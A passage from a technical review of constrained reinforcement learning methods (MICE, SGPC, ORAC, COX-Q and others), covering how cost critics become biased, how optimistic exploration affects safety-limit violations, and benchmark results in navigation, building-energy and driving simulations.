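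$$c^I(s) = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{\xi}{\ell_i^2 + \xi}}, \qquad \xi = 0.001,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the distance to neighbour $i$, measured after a random projection that compresses the states to save computing time. If all ten neighbours are identical to the current state, the intrinsic cost is 3.2. At a distance of 0.1 it is 0.95, and at a distance of 1 it is only 0.1. (MICE then rescales these values.) The critic's target becomes $c + w\,c^I + \gamma Q_c(s',a')$, with an adjustable weight $w$.

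MICE sets the weight $w$ by comparing the critic's estimate with the discounted cost of recent trajectories, raising $w$ if the estimate was too low and lowering it if too high. The formula also multiplies $w$ by $\gamma^n$ at the $n$-th update, so the intrinsic cost shrinks toward zero. Gao and colleagues need this decay to prove that the critic converges to the correct values, and their proof covers only problems small enough to store the critic's values in a table. But at $\gamma = 0.99$, $\gamma^n$ is below 0.7% after 500 updates, so a bias that appeared later in training would get almost no correction.

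They also prove a bound on the cost after each update. It equals CPO's bound minus $I$, the total intrinsic cost the new policy is expected to incur. Lowering the cost limit by $I$ would tighten CPO's bound by the same amount, and the new bound is usually still too loose to be informative.

The experiments give a better reason to prefer a targeted correction to a lower limit. Gao and colleagues combined MICE with CPO and with the on-policy Lagrangian method, then tested it on four navigation and four running tasks with a cost limit of 25, using 10 million steps and six runs per method. MICE had fewer violations than the original methods and about the same reward or more, and the bias in its cost estimates approached zero. When they replaced the intrinsic cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15, reward fell, and the constant of 5 led to more violations than the constant of 3. A constant raises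 every state's estimated cost by the same amount, so the agent can't use it to tell which states to avoid.

MICE is on-policy and uses 10 million steps, at least 20 times as many as CAL. Li and colleagues think the idea could carry over to off-policy learning. One obstacle is that the memory should match the current policy, so MICE refills it from the latest data and allows only small policy changes. MICE also stores every state with a positive cost, so a faulty sensor would cause it to mark harmless states as dangerous. Gao and colleagues suggest storing states by their expected future cost instead, which is less sensitive to a single bad reading.

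### SGPC: a second multiplier that does not fall

In *SGPC*, Liu and colleagues mainly address what happens after the policy has become safe, when λ falls and reward again dominates the objective. They add a second constraint, the safety-guiding policy constraint, with its own multiplier μ.

For each state in a batch, the learner makes small random changes to the actor's proposed action, 15 of them on running tasks and 63 on navigation tasks. It then picks the change $\Delta a$, which may be zero, that minimises

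$$0.1\,\lVert \Delta a \rVert_1 + \max\big(0,\; Q_c(s, a+\Delta a) - \hat g - \bar d\big),$$

where $\lVert \Delta a \rVert_1$ is the total size of the change and $\hat g$ corrects the critic's bias. A change is worthwhile only if it lowers the predicted excess by more than a tenth of its size. If the action already looks safe, the best change is zero and the constraint has no effect. Otherwise, training pulls the actor towards the safer action with a strength of μ.

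The multiplier μ rises whenever the search finds a safer action and never falls. If the policy drifts back over the limit, the pull therefore returns at full strength, whereas λ would have to build up again. SGPC does all this during training updates and, unlike the safety critics of 2020, doesn't block actions, so the agent still executes the actor's own action.

The correction $\hat g$ is the critic's average estimate over a batch minus the average discounted cost measured in recent episodes. If the critic's average is 2.0 and the measured cost is 2.6, SGPC adds 0.6 to every estimate in the search. Liu and colleagues call this a heuristic, because the batch contains states from all stages of an episode while the measured cost is discounted from the start of each episode. If costs tend to come late in episodes, discounting makes the measured cost too low, and the correction makes the learner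 less cautious.

The λ update doesn't use this correction, and it evaluates the cost of the adjusted action $a + \Delta a$, not of the action the agent will take. The search picked the adjusted action for its low estimated cost, as the policy did in the ten-action example. SGPC therefore probably underestimates cost when it updates λ, so it relies more on μ.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a limit of 25, using five runs and 100 test episodes per run. The table compares SAC-Lagrangian with and without SGPC on six of those tasks.

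| Task | SAC-Lagrangian: return | Cost | With SGPC: return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,331 | 22.1 | 2,886 | 7.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,322 | 195.3 | 2,658 | 0.0 |
| Walker2d | 921 | 27.1 | 2,831 | 1.5 |
| PointGoal | 20.6 | 21.3 | 25.6 | 12.6 |
| CarGoal | 34.8 | 25.9 | 31.8 | 13.0 |
| PointButton | 32.6 | 26.9 | 29.4 | 14.4 |

SGPC kept the mean cost within the limit on all eight tasks, and did so again when it was added to TD3, another off-policy algorithm. SAC-Lagrangian exceeded the limit on four. On Ant, Walker2d and PointGoal, SGPC raised reward and lowered cost. On CarGoal and PointButton, its return was about a tenth lower, and its cost was only just over half the limit.

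This caution reduced reward more under tighter limits. On PointGoal with a cost limit of 15, SAC with SGPC had a reward of 19.4 and a cost of 4.1, while TD3 with a more elaborate controller for λ had a reward of 24.4 and a cost of 11.5, also within the limit.

Most of the benefit seems to come from the term that pulls towards safer actions. Without it, the return on Ant fell from 2,886 to 1,580 and the cost rose from 7.0 to 15.5. Liu and colleagues did not test the method without $\hat g$, so it is unclear how much the bias correction contributes. Searching more thoroughly for safer actions did not reliably help. On Hopper, the cost was 4.0 with 16 candidates, 41.9 with 64 and 1.0 with 1,024. These large, irregular differences suggest that five runs are too few for reliable detailed comparisons. The tests also leave out CAL, and the tables report only test costs.

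### Two biases in opposite directions

The SQRL paper raises the opposite concern, that unsafe behaviour from old policies would make a critic too pessimistic. Both biases are real. The actor's preference for actions with low estimated cost lowers the estimates for the actions it chooses, while old states close to hazards raise the average over the buffer.

The balance between the two biases can therefore change during training, and they can cancel out. In an earlier example, a policy's true discounted cost was 1.5, but the average over an old buffer was 2.75. If the critic also underestimated by 1.25, its average would match the true cost only because the two errors cancelled, and would start to fall below it as the old states left the buffer. When Li and colleagues measured the bias on navigation tasks, they found that costs were underestimated early in training, and that the existing methods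 later became either too cautious or unstable.

An upper bound can't correct an overestimate of cost, because it only raises the estimate. If old data have already made the critic pessimistic, CAL's margin adds to the error. MICE compares its estimates with measured costs, but its weight $w$ can't go below zero, so it can only remove its own correction, not lower the original estimate. SGPC's $\hat g$ can move estimates in either direction, but only by the same amount for every state and action. Safe Langevin Soft Actor-Critic uses measured episode costs for λ, which keeps underestimation and overestimation out of λ but not out of the actor.

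## Optimistic exploration with a risk-averse critic, 2019 to 2025

Even with an accurate cost critic, an agent can do harm while it collects data. SAC draws its training actions from a symmetric bell curve, so the noise is as likely to push a robot towards a hazard as away from it.

Suppose a policy's mean action is safe, but actions more than 1.5 standard deviations from it towards the hazard are not. Each step then has a 6.7% chance of an unsafe action. Over fifty steps with independent noise, the chance of at least one is $1 - 0.933^{50}$, or about 97%. The same policy has a cost of zero when tested with its mean action, like Q-learning's finished policy on the cliff grid. The mean action would have to stay about 3.1 standard deviations from the unsafe range to lower the risk over fifty steps to 5%.

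The actor could instead narrow its spread of actions near the hazard. The cost critic's targets include the effect of the policy's own noise, which pushes the actor towards a narrower spread, but the entropy bonus rewards a wider one. For a Gaussian policy, doubling the standard deviation adds 0.69β to the bonus per action dimension, whether the robot is in open space or at the edge of a hazard. SAC also adjusts β to keep the average entropy near a preset level, so a policy that becomes less random in one place has to become more random elsewhere.

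The bonus can even make the final policy worse, as Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) show with a small example in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*. The agent chooses between two states. In the good state, a tenth of the possible actions earn 1 and the rest earn −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1. At β = 1, the good state's value, including the bonus, is about −0.6 because the agent must keep to a narrow range of actions. The bad state's value is about −0.3 because the agent can act at random there at no loss. SAC learned to enter the bad state, while PPO learned to enter the good one. By the same calculation, SAC would rank the states correctly if β were below about 0.87.

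Like an agent in the bad state, a vehicle that can no longer avoid leaving the road loses nothing by acting randomly, because its actions hardly matter. In more realistic simulations, Zhang and colleagues found that SAC did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot. SAC did better on three other tasks, where the extra randomness helped it escape mediocre solutions. None of these tasks had a separate cost limit.

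### Optimistic Actor-Critic

Exploring with symmetric noise is also wasteful. In *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic*, Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues (2019) point out that a policy changes gradually, so earlier versions have often already tried the actions on one side of its current mean. They also describe what they call pessimistic underexploration. SAC uses the lower of two reward estimates, and if that estimate has a false peak, the policy narrows around the peak and stops collecting the data that would correct it.

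Their algorithm, Optimistic Actor-Critic (OAC), trains the target policy much as SAC does but explores with a different one. It takes the mean $m_r$ of the two reward critics and their standard deviation $\sigma_r$, which is half the difference between them, and forms an upper bound:

$$Q_r^{\text{up}}(s,a) = m_r(s,a) + k_r\,\sigma_r(s,a) .$$

SAC's minimum of two critics is the same expression with $k_r = -1$. For exploration, Ciosek and colleagues tuned $k_r$ to between 4 and 5, which favors actions whose value is uncertain.

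At each step, OAC shifts the mean action in the direction that raises this bound fastest, within a trust region. If $a_T$ is the target policy's mean action, $\Sigma$ its covariance and $g$ the gradient of the bound at $a_T$, the new mean is

$$a_E = a_T + \sqrt{2\delta}\;\frac{\Sigma g}{\sqrt{g^\top \Sigma\, g}} .$$

The formula leaves the spread unchanged. With a one-dimensional action, it moves the mean by $\sqrt{2\delta}$ standard deviations, up or down according to the sign of $g$. The size of $g$ makes no difference, so a slight preference shifts the mean as far as a strong one.

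On the Humanoid walking task, OAC reached an average return of 5,033, against 4,586 for SAC. The gains on other robots were smaller or unclear. Ciosek and colleagues argue that the trust region makes catastrophically bad actions less likely, but the region is large. The tuned shift was 6.86 standard deviations in one set-up and 3.69 in another, which correspond to KL divergences of about 24 and 7. By comparison, CPO limited the KL divergence between successive policies to 0.01.

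OAC has no cost term. In the example with the unsafe range 1.5 standard deviations away, a shift of 3.69 towards the hazard makes about 99% of actions unsafe, and a shift the other way removes practically all the risk. The direction depends only on reward, and there are two reasons to expect the dangerous one. An agent that has learned to avoid a region has little data from it, so its reward critics are likely to disagree there, which raises the upper bound. The other reason concerns the policy itself. When a constrained actor has settled on an action, the pull of reward and the push of cost roughly cancel, so that

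$$\nabla_a Q_r \approx \lambda\, \nabla_a Q_c .$$

If exploration then follows the reward gradient alone, it also moves toward higher cost. OAC is therefore most likely to push a policy over its cost limit when that limit is the only thing holding the policy back. Li and colleagues warn more generally that exploration without a cost constraint can mislead the agent into risky areas.

### An agent that takes neither route

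An agent can also explore too little because it is cautious about cost. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) introduced the standard illustration, the Guarded Maze. A short path to the goal passes a spot where a guard sometimes demands a large payment, and a long path avoids the guard. The agent can't see in advance whether the guard is there.

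McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues gave the maze a separate cost in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. The short path costs 20 when the guard is present, which happens in 15% or 10% of episodes, and 2 otherwise. The long path always costs 4. The cost limit is 5 and α is 0.05. The short path costs 4.7 or 3.8 on average, so it satisfies a limit on the mean, and SAC-Lagrangian took it in every run. But the worst 5% of episodes on the short path all cost 20, so a risk-averse agent should take the long one.

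WCSAC often took neither path, avoiding both costs but never reaching the goal, although each step loses a point of reward, up to 32, and the goal is worth 16. McCarthy and colleagues reason that the critic overestimated the cost of the long path. An overestimate of just over 1 is enough to make a path with a cost of 4 appear to break the limit. The error can then persist, as it can with the safety critics that block actions.

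This explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. The failure was more common with the rarer guard, who isn't on the long path. Perhaps the agent relies on the short path for longer when the guard is rarer, so it has less experience of the long path when the short one begins to look dangerous.

Greenberg and colleagues had explained a similar failure differently. Their agents maximise the CVaR of the return and learn only from the worst episodes in each batch. Early in training, up to 90% of episodes reached neither the guard nor the goal, so the worst 5% all had the same low return and the agents couldn't learn from them how to improve. The rare successes were never used for learning. Greenberg and colleagues call this problem "blindness to success" and avoid it by starting with α = 1 and lowering it gradually. WCSAC applies CVaR only to cost and learns about reward from all its data,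 so this explanation doesn't directly apply to it.

### ORAC

McCarthy and colleagues keep α fixed and change how the agent explores. Their method, Optimistic Risk-averse Actor Critic (ORAC), adds OAC's shifted exploration to WCSAC, using a high estimate of reward and a low estimate of tail cost.

For the cost, ORAC trains several quantile critics. At each quantile level $j$ it takes the mean $m_j$ of their estimates and subtracts $k_c$ times their standard deviation $\sigma_j$. It then averages the results over the $K$ levels in the worst fraction α:

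$$\Gamma_\alpha^{\text{low}}(s,a) = \frac1K \sum_{j=1}^{K} \big(m_j(s,a) - k_c\,\sigma_j(s,a)\big) .$$

The exploration gradient is

$$g = \nabla_a\big[\,Q_r^{\text{up}}(s,a) - \lambda_E\,\Gamma_\alpha^{\text{low}}(s,a)\,\big], \qquad \lambda_E = \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \Gamma_\alpha^{\text{low}} - \bar d\,\big),$$

and ORAC uses it to shift the mean action as OAC does. The weight $\lambda_E$ is the learned multiplier λ, raised if the optimistic cost estimate exceeds the limit and lowered if it doesn't. This is the same adjustment as in CAL's augmented Lagrangian with ν = 1, but ORAC makes it separately at every step the agent takes.

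The lower bound reduces the risk estimate more where the critics disagree, so known risks stay high. Suppose λ is 2, the limit is 5 and $k_c$ is 2, as in the maze experiments. For the unfamiliar long path, the critics' tail estimates average 7 with a standard deviation of 1.5, so the bound is 4 and the weight on cost falls to 1. For the familiar short path, they average 20 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the bound is 19 and the weight rises to 16. The agent is therefore encouraged to explore the long path while still avoiding the short one.

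In ORAC's formula, the shift starts at 4 standard deviations and shrinks linearly to zero by the end of training. Optimism affects only the choice of actions. The actor, the critics and λ learn as in WCSAC, so the optimistic estimates can influence them only through the data in the replay buffer.

### Results in the maze, in navigation and in a building

The table shows how many of ten runs learned the long path and the average number of training steps, counting each failed run as 500,000 steps.

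| Method | Guard in 15%: successes | Steps | Guard in 10%: successes | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WCSAC | 6 | 308,000 | 3 | 425,000 |
| ORAC | 10 | 230,000 | 8 | 263,000 |

Over both settings, ORAC succeeded in 18 of 20 runs and WCSAC in nine. It is less clear that ORAC is faster. Among successful runs, WCSAC was faster with the more common guard, averaging 180,000 steps to ORAC's 230,000, while ORAC was faster with the rarer one, averaging about 204,000 steps to WCSAC's 250,000. McCarthy and colleagues helped both methods by adding a small reward in one corner after early agents failed to explore the long path enough.

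The next experiments used PointGoal and PointButton in Safety-Gymnasium, with a cost limit of 10 over 400-step episodes. Each method had ten runs of 5 million steps, with 100 test episodes per run. "Tail cost" is the CVaR that each method constrains.

| Method | PointGoal: return | Tail cost | PointButton: return | Tail cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 33.8 | 8.7 | 14.2 | 11.9 |
| ORAC, α = 0.5 | 34.2 | 8.9 | 13.9 | 9.6 |
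| WCSAC, α = 0.25 | 32.1 | 10.6 | 10.1 | 11.4 |
| ORAC, α = 0.25 | 32.8 | 10.0 | 11.2 | 12.7 |

The differences in return are all smaller than the reported spread between runs. ORAC's clearest success is PointButton at α = 0.5, where it met the limit and WCSAC did not. But this result depends on the settings, because McCarthy and colleagues tried seven other combinations of optimism and number of critics on that task, mostly with four runs each, and only one kept the tail cost within 10. At α = 0.25 with eight critics, ORAC did much better than WCSAC, with a return of 12.7 and a tail cost of 8.2, compared with 6.7 and 12.0 for WCSAC.

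How the critic calculates CVaR mattered more than exploration. Both methods in the table use the threshold formula of Kim, Cho and colleagues, because WCSAC exceeded the cost limit with its original quantile average. In a separate comparison on PointButton at α = 0.5, WCSAC had a tail cost of 25.8 with the quantile average and 13.0 with the threshold formula. In the maze, however, agents using the threshold formula never found the solution, so the experiments there use the quantile average.

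The most realistic test was CityLearn, a simulation of energy use in buildings. The agent tries to reduce a building's demand on the grid while keeping the indoor temperature comfortable. Power cuts occur at random and affect about 10% of time steps, so a careful agent stores electricity in a battery beforehand. An episode lasts a month, or 720 steps. The cost limit is 720, which allows one unit of cost per step on average, and α is 0.05.

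| Method | Return | Mean cost | Mean of worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | −606 | 773 | 861 |
| WCSAC | −1,418 | 623 | 700 |
| ORAC | −1,299 | 630 | 703 |

ORAC's return was about 8% better than WCSAC's, and both stayed within the limit. This is stronger evidence than the navigation results, since the difference is nearly three standard errors if the reported spread is the standard deviation across the ten runs. During power cuts, the temperature was uncomfortable in 65% of steps with ORAC, 70% with WCSAC and 73% with SAC-Lagrangian. The agent can't influence when the power fails, so ORAC can only have gained by preparing better for these rare events.

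### The price of optimism about cost

All these costs come from tests of the target policy. McCarthy and colleagues state that ORAC, like WCSAC, does not guarantee safe exploration but aims for policies that are safe at deployment.

There is also reason to expect ORAC to exceed the cost limit while it collects data. Suppose the target policy's tail cost, as estimated by the average of the critics, is exactly at the limit. If the critics disagree at all, the lower bound is below the limit, so $\lambda_E$ is below λ. The reward term then outweighs the cost term, and the agent shifts towards higher cost unless the uncertainty terms push it in another direction. The length of the shift doesn't depend on the size of the imbalance, so early in training even a small imbalance moves the agent a full 4 standard deviations.

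Li and colleagues tested this kind of exploration by adding it to their own critics. On tasks with a speed limit, it raised the training cost compared with using the critics alone. In navigation it made little difference, because obstacles are sparse and reward and cost seldom conflict. In simulated driving, an ORAC-style agent had about twice as many unsafe events during training as SAC-Lagrangian.

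If an agent acts on a cost estimate that is too low, it at least corrects the estimate. But it incurs real costs in doing so, and it may have to incur them again in each new region.

Theoretical work had already separated the two kinds of optimism. In *DOPE*, Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) study problems small enough to store in a table, and require the expected cost to stay within the limit in every training episode. They explain that an agent that is optimistic about everything may choose a policy that is safe only under its optimistic model. Their algorithm is optimistic about reward and about how the environment behaves, but it adds an uncertainty term to the cost, whereas ORAC subtracts one. It starts from a known safe policy and, with high probability, never breaks the limit during learning.

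Pessimism slows learning. When Bura and colleagues implemented an earlier method that was more pessimistic overall, it kept returning to the starting policy for long periods. Risk aversion slows learning further. Suppose standing still has zero cost, the cost limit is 5, and a cautious agent must assume that a new path will cost 20. The agent can try the path in a quarter of episodes if the limit applies to the mean cost, but in only 1.25% if it applies to the mean cost of the worst 5% of episodes, because the permitted share is proportional to α, the fraction of worst episodes averaged.

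*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar division to neural networks. Its method, SOOPER, learns a model of the environment and explores optimistically. Before each action, it adds the discounted cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the discounted future cost if the agent takes the action and then switches to a known safe policy. If the total reaches the limit, the agent follows the safe policy instead. For example, with a discounted limit of 2.5 and 1.8 already accumulated, the agent can take an action with an estimated future cost of 0.6, but not one with an estimate of 0.8.

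Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this keeps the expected cost within the limit in every training episode. The proof assumes that the model's uncertainty estimates cover its actual errors and that the starting policy is safe in every environment that is plausible under the initial model. SOOPER outperformed other safe-exploration methods in simulation, and the researchers tested it on a real robot. The guarantee doesn't cover the tail of the cost distribution, and someone has to provide the safe policy before learning begins.

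## Exploration kept within a cost limit, 2026

Wendl and colleagues' SOOPER can limit training cost because it starts with a safe policy and learns a model of the environment. Constrained Optimistic eXploration Q-learning (COX-Q), which Li and colleagues introduced in March 2026, is meant to limit training cost without either. Like Optimistic Actor-Critic and ORAC, it does not change the target policy and shifts the mean action while the agent collects data, but it chooses the direction and length of that shift differently.

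### A direction that worsens neither estimate

Like ORAC, COX-Q takes a high estimate of reward and a low estimate of cost at each step. Their gradients with respect to the action are $g_r$ and $g_c$. It then compares the critics' mean cost estimate with the discounted limit. If the estimate is within the limit, the agent explores along $g_r$ and ignores cost. (The paper's pseudo-code uses $g_r - \lambda g_c$ here, which is more cautious when λ is large.)

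If the estimate is over the limit, the starting direction is $g = g_r - \lambda g_c$, and COX-Q checks two conditions:

$$g_r^\top \Sigma\, g \ge 0, \qquad g_c^\top \Sigma\, g \le 0,$$

where Σ is the covariance of the policy's actions. The first means that a small move along the shift doesn't lower the reward estimate, and the second that it doesn't raise the cost estimate. If $g$ breaks either condition, the two gradients conflict, and COX-Q projects $g$ onto the nearest direction that satisfies both.

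Suppose a robot's action has a forward and a leftward component, Σ is the identity matrix, and a hazard lies ahead and slightly to the left. Let $g_r = (4, 0)$ and $g_c = (2, 1)$. At λ = 0.5, the starting direction is $(3, -0.5)$, almost straight ahead, which raises the cost estimate. The projection gives $(0.8, -1.6)$, mostly to the right, which still raises the reward estimate but leaves the cost estimate unchanged. At λ = 3, the starting direction is $(-2, -3)$, backward and to the right, which lowers the reward estimate. The projection gives $(0, -3)$, directly to the right, which lowers the cost estimate without lowering the reward estimate.

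A sidestep needs at least two action dimensions. If a vehicle can only accelerate or brake, and accelerating raises both the estimated reward and the estimated cost, no change to its action can improve one estimate without worsening the other.

COX-Q resolves conflicts between gradients in the action, before the agent takes it, whereas earlier methods resolved them in the network's weights during updates.

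### A step that stops at the limit

The next choice is how far to move. Let $g^*$ be the chosen direction, $\bar Q_c$ the mean cost estimate, and $s$ the rate at which $\bar Q_c$ rises as the agent moves along $g^*$. If $\eta$ is the longest step that the trust region allows, COX-Q uses

$$\eta^* = \begin{cases} \eta & \text{if } s < 0, \\ \min\big(\eta,\ (d - \bar Q_c)/s\big) & \text{if } s > 0 \text{ and } \bar Q_c \le d, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

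With a limit of 10, a predicted cost of 8 and a slope of 4, the agent may take a step of $(10 - 8)/4 = 0.5$, even if the trust region allows a step of 1. The predicted cost after the step is 10. If the predicted cost were 11 before the step, the agent would not move in a direction that raises cost, but would take the full step in one that lowers it.

Together, the projection and step-length rules can have the odd effect of preventing any shift. In the λ = 0.5 example, the projection makes the cost slope zero along the chosen direction. If the critics agree, the mean estimate also has zero slope, so the step-length rule sets the shift to zero. The agent shifts only if the critics disagree in a way that makes the mean estimate fall. At λ = 3, the slope is negative, so the agent makes the full shift.

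The method depends on an accurate critic. If the true cost in the worked example is 9.5 rather than the estimated 8, the same step of 0.5 leads to a cost of 11.5. The slope is also measured only at the current mean action, while the maximum shift spans several standard deviations. Li and colleagues say that their derivation assumes accurate value estimates, and that the method doesn't effectively control training cost when the estimates are poor, "especially in the early stage of training".

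Even with a perfect critic, testing each action separately can miss an increase in total cost. $Q_c(s,a)$ is the expected cost of taking one action and then following the target policy, but the agent shifts its action again at every later step. By the identity behind CPO, the small added costs accumulate. At $\gamma = 0.975$, shifts that each add only 0.1 to the predicted cost can raise the total by $0.1/(1-\gamma) = 4$, from 8 to 12, even though every step passes the test.

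COX-Q therefore needs feedback from costs that the agent has actually incurred. It averages the cost of recent transitions in the replay buffer and adjusts the size δ of the trust region, so that the shifts shrink when recent cost is above the limit and grow, up to a maximum, when it is below. Li and colleagues give another reason for this step: near the best action, the sign of the slope flips at random, and full-length shifts would amount to extra noise. (The printed formula minimises δ times the unused allowance, which would shrink the shifts when the agent is safe. The sign is presumably a misprint.)

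The feedback can remove the extra risk that comes from optimism, but no other risk. At δ = 0, the agent still acts with SAC's ordinary noise around the target policy's action, and COX-Q never blocks an action. A small δ also shortens the shifts that would have lowered cost.

### Truncated quantile critics

The other main component of COX-Q is its truncated quantile critics, which come from a 2020 method for unconstrained tasks. That method pools the quantile estimates of several critics, sorts them and discards the highest to counter overestimated reward, then uses the rest as a training target. Li and colleagues do the same for reward, but discard the lowest estimates for cost.

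Suppose two cost critics estimate five quantiles each: 0, 0, 1, 2, 7 and 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. The pooled mean is 2. Discarding the three lowest values, all zeros, raises it to about 2.9. COX-Q uses five critics for cost and five for reward, with 25 or 32 quantiles each, so changing the number of discarded values adjusts the correction in small steps.

CAL adds its safety margin only when it updates the actor and λ. Truncation instead changes the critics' targets, so its effect builds up through bootstrapping, as the underestimation does. This makes the effect strong, and easily too strong where most costs really are zero. In navigation, Li and colleagues found that discarding too many values can hinder learning. They therefore kept the pooled critics but switched truncation off, and updated the actor and λ using an upper bound on the mean cost of the worst half of outcomes, as in WCSAC.

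### Speed limits and navigation

The first benchmark has four simulated robots that earn reward for moving forwards and incur a cost of 1 at each step above a speed threshold. Over ten runs per method, COX-Q learned faster than the on-policy methods and earned high returns, and its test costs quickly fell to nearly zero. Its training cost stayed close to the limit on every robot through the middle and late phases, while each of the other methods had higher training costs on at least one robot. The paper gives the limit as 5 per episode in the main text and 25 in the appendix, so it is unclear how strict the limit was. The humanoid was also a poor test of the other methods' safety, because none of them produced a walk fast enough to exceed the limit.

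A test cost near zero means the trained policy stays far below the cost limit. Li and colleagues present this as an advantage of truncation. It may also mean the policy earns less reward than the limit would allow, though COX-Q's returns were still high.

The ablation tested COX-Q without its exploration rule and, separately, with ORAC's rule in its place. All versions with the new critics had higher returns than the rival methods, so the critics account for most of the gain in return. On the speed tasks, COX-Q's exploration raised training cost, as ORAC's did, but kept it within the limit. An agent with the same critics but no optimism had a lower training cost, and its return was not clearly lower.

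The second benchmark consists of five navigation tasks with a cost limit of 10 over 400 steps. COX-Q matched or beat the returns of the other off-policy methods. Its lead was clearest on the two car-and-button tasks and on one where the robot pushes an object to a goal. Its training and test costs both ended below the limit. On-policy methods also kept to the limit but had much lower returns.

But the exploration rule had almost nothing to do with this. In the first 200,000 steps, reward and cost gradients conflicted in fewer than 10% of steps, and in fewer than 2% on the pushing task. Hazards are scattered, so at most positions slightly changing the action doesn't affect predicted cost, and there is no conflict for the rule to resolve. Li and colleagues add that the two signals are on a similar scale here, whereas conflicts tend to arise when one is much larger than the other. In the ablation,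 COX-Q's exploration made as little difference here as ORAC's.

Early in training, both training and test costs exceeded the limit because the critic had seen few collisions and underestimated the cost. In COX-Q, an underestimate allows a longer step, and if it brings the predicted cost under the limit, it also turns off the conflict test. Li and colleagues conclude that with sparse costs this bias is "the major bottleneck, rather than the exploration mechanism". They suggest replaying informative transitions more often, or relabelling past attempts so that more of them provide a useful signal.

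### Simulated driving

The hardest benchmark uses the SMARTS driving simulator, in which the other cars react to the agent. The car has to either overtake on a two-lane highway, or turn left at a T-junction or an intersection without traffic lights and then change lanes. The agent picks an acceleration and a steering rate four times a second. Colliding, leaving the road or driving on the wrong side incurs a cost of 10 and ends the episode.

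Li and colleagues chose this simple cost after several other designs failed. When they set a lower cost for leaving the road than for a collision, the car learned to drive off the road whenever a collision was hard to avoid. When unsafe events didn't end the episode, the car could stay off the road until time ran out, which filled the replay buffer with useless data. Penalties based on time to collision sped up early learning but produced a worse final policy.

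The driving test set the cost limit at 0.01, which allows one unsafe event in 1,000 episodes. No method came near that. The limit was set this low mainly so that the agent would always exceed it and stay in the region where COX-Q checks for conflicts. The adjustment from recent cost would then have shrunk every shift to zero, so that adjustment was switched off. The test therefore covers the choice of direction and the per-step rule, but not the feedback that ties training cost to the limit.

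Each method had a single training run of 512,000 steps, followed by 2,000 test episodes per scenario. The ORAC variant uses the same kind of critics as COX-Q. "Unsafe events" are collisions and departures from the road during training.

| Scenario | Measure | SAC-Lagrangian | CAL | ORAC variant | COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | Unsafe events, training | 1,570 | 1,544 | 3,215 | 1,665 |
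| | Collisions, test | 194 | 186 | 97 | 99 |
| | Timeouts, test | 2 | 1 | 887 | 0 |
| Intersection | Unsafe events, training | 1,755 | 739 | 3,589 | 1,123 |
| | Collisions, test | 33 | 23 | 18 | 12 |
| | Timeouts, test | 0 | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| T-junction | Unsafe events, training | 1,965 | 1,675 | 3,837 | 1,794 |
| | Collisions, test | 55 | 36 | 28 | 21 |
| | Timeouts, test | 0 | 17 | 86 | 5 |

COX-Q cut unsafe events in training by 48% to 69% compared with the ORAC variant. It also nearly eliminated timeouts, episodes in which the car fails to reach its goal within a minute. The ORAC variant timed out in 44% of test episodes in overtaking, so its collision count there is low partly because the car never overtook in those episodes.

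CAL, which has no optimistic exploration, had fewer unsafe events during training than COX-Q in all three scenarios, by a third at the intersection and by about 7% in the other two. But COX-Q's finished policy had roughly half as many test collisions as CAL's. Over the three scenarios, COX-Q had 624 more unsafe events than CAL in training and 115 fewer in 6,000 test episodes, counting collisions and departures from the road. At that rate, the unsafe events avoided in use would offset the extra ones in training after about 33,000 episodes, if simulated and real harm count equally.

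The better critics probably explain part of that advantage. At the intersection and T-junction combined, CAL had 59 test collisions, the ORAC variant had 46 and COX-Q had 33. With only one run each, any estimate of how much the critics contributed is a guess, and chance would often produce a gap as large as the one between 18 and 12 collisions at the intersection. Li and colleagues did not run the critics without optimism in this benchmark, which would have been the most informative comparison.

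COX-Q's unsafe events are still frequent in absolute terms. At the intersection, it had about one every two minutes of simulated driving during training, and its finished policy had seven per 1,000 episodes, seven times the limit. In overtaking, the finished policy had about 50 per 1,000 episodes. Li and colleagues attribute part of the overtaking rate to the simulator, whose cars change lanes instantly and without signalling.

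### Better estimates in place of bolder exploration

The same group's next method, *COP-Q* (Li, Zanger and colleagues, 2026), changes the critics but not exploration. The researchers observe that using separate safety margins for reward and cost means assuming the worst about both at once. This is needlessly pessimistic if the critics that estimate a lower cost for an action also tend to estimate a lower reward, because the two worst cases then rarely coincide. COP-Q measures the correlation between the two sets of estimates. It sets the cost margin without regard to reward, then adjusts the reward margin for the correlation.

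In a test where a fall ends the episode, the correlation for the humanoid was −0.41. With the paper's settings, this correlation reduces the reward margin from 0.71 to 0.36 standard deviations. COP-Q's final policies fell 31 times in 1,000 test episodes, averaged over ten runs, while three versions of SAC that combine the margins in other ways fell more than 900 times. For the ant, where the correlation was close to zero, COP-Q was no safer than the others. On three of the four navigation tasks, COP-Q achieved a return comparable to ORAC's without optimistic exploration.

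COP-Q also works poorly with sparse safety signals. The humanoid result depends on a signal that combines staying upright with forward speed. When Li, Zanger and colleagues changed the signal to simply 1 for staying upright, the critics' safety estimates hardly differed, the correlation became unreliable, and COP-Q lost its advantage and trained unstably on two of the robots.

The benchmark suite *CRAX* (2026) also measures cost during training. It reports the average overshoot as a fraction of the limit, so a score of 0.5 means that cost exceeded the limit by half on average. On its humanoid speed task, every method met the limit at the end of training, but all except one exceeded it during training. CRAX computes this score from evaluations of the current policy, so it would not include the cost of exploration for an off-policy method that explores with a different policy, as COX-Q does.

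### Safe-Support Q-learning

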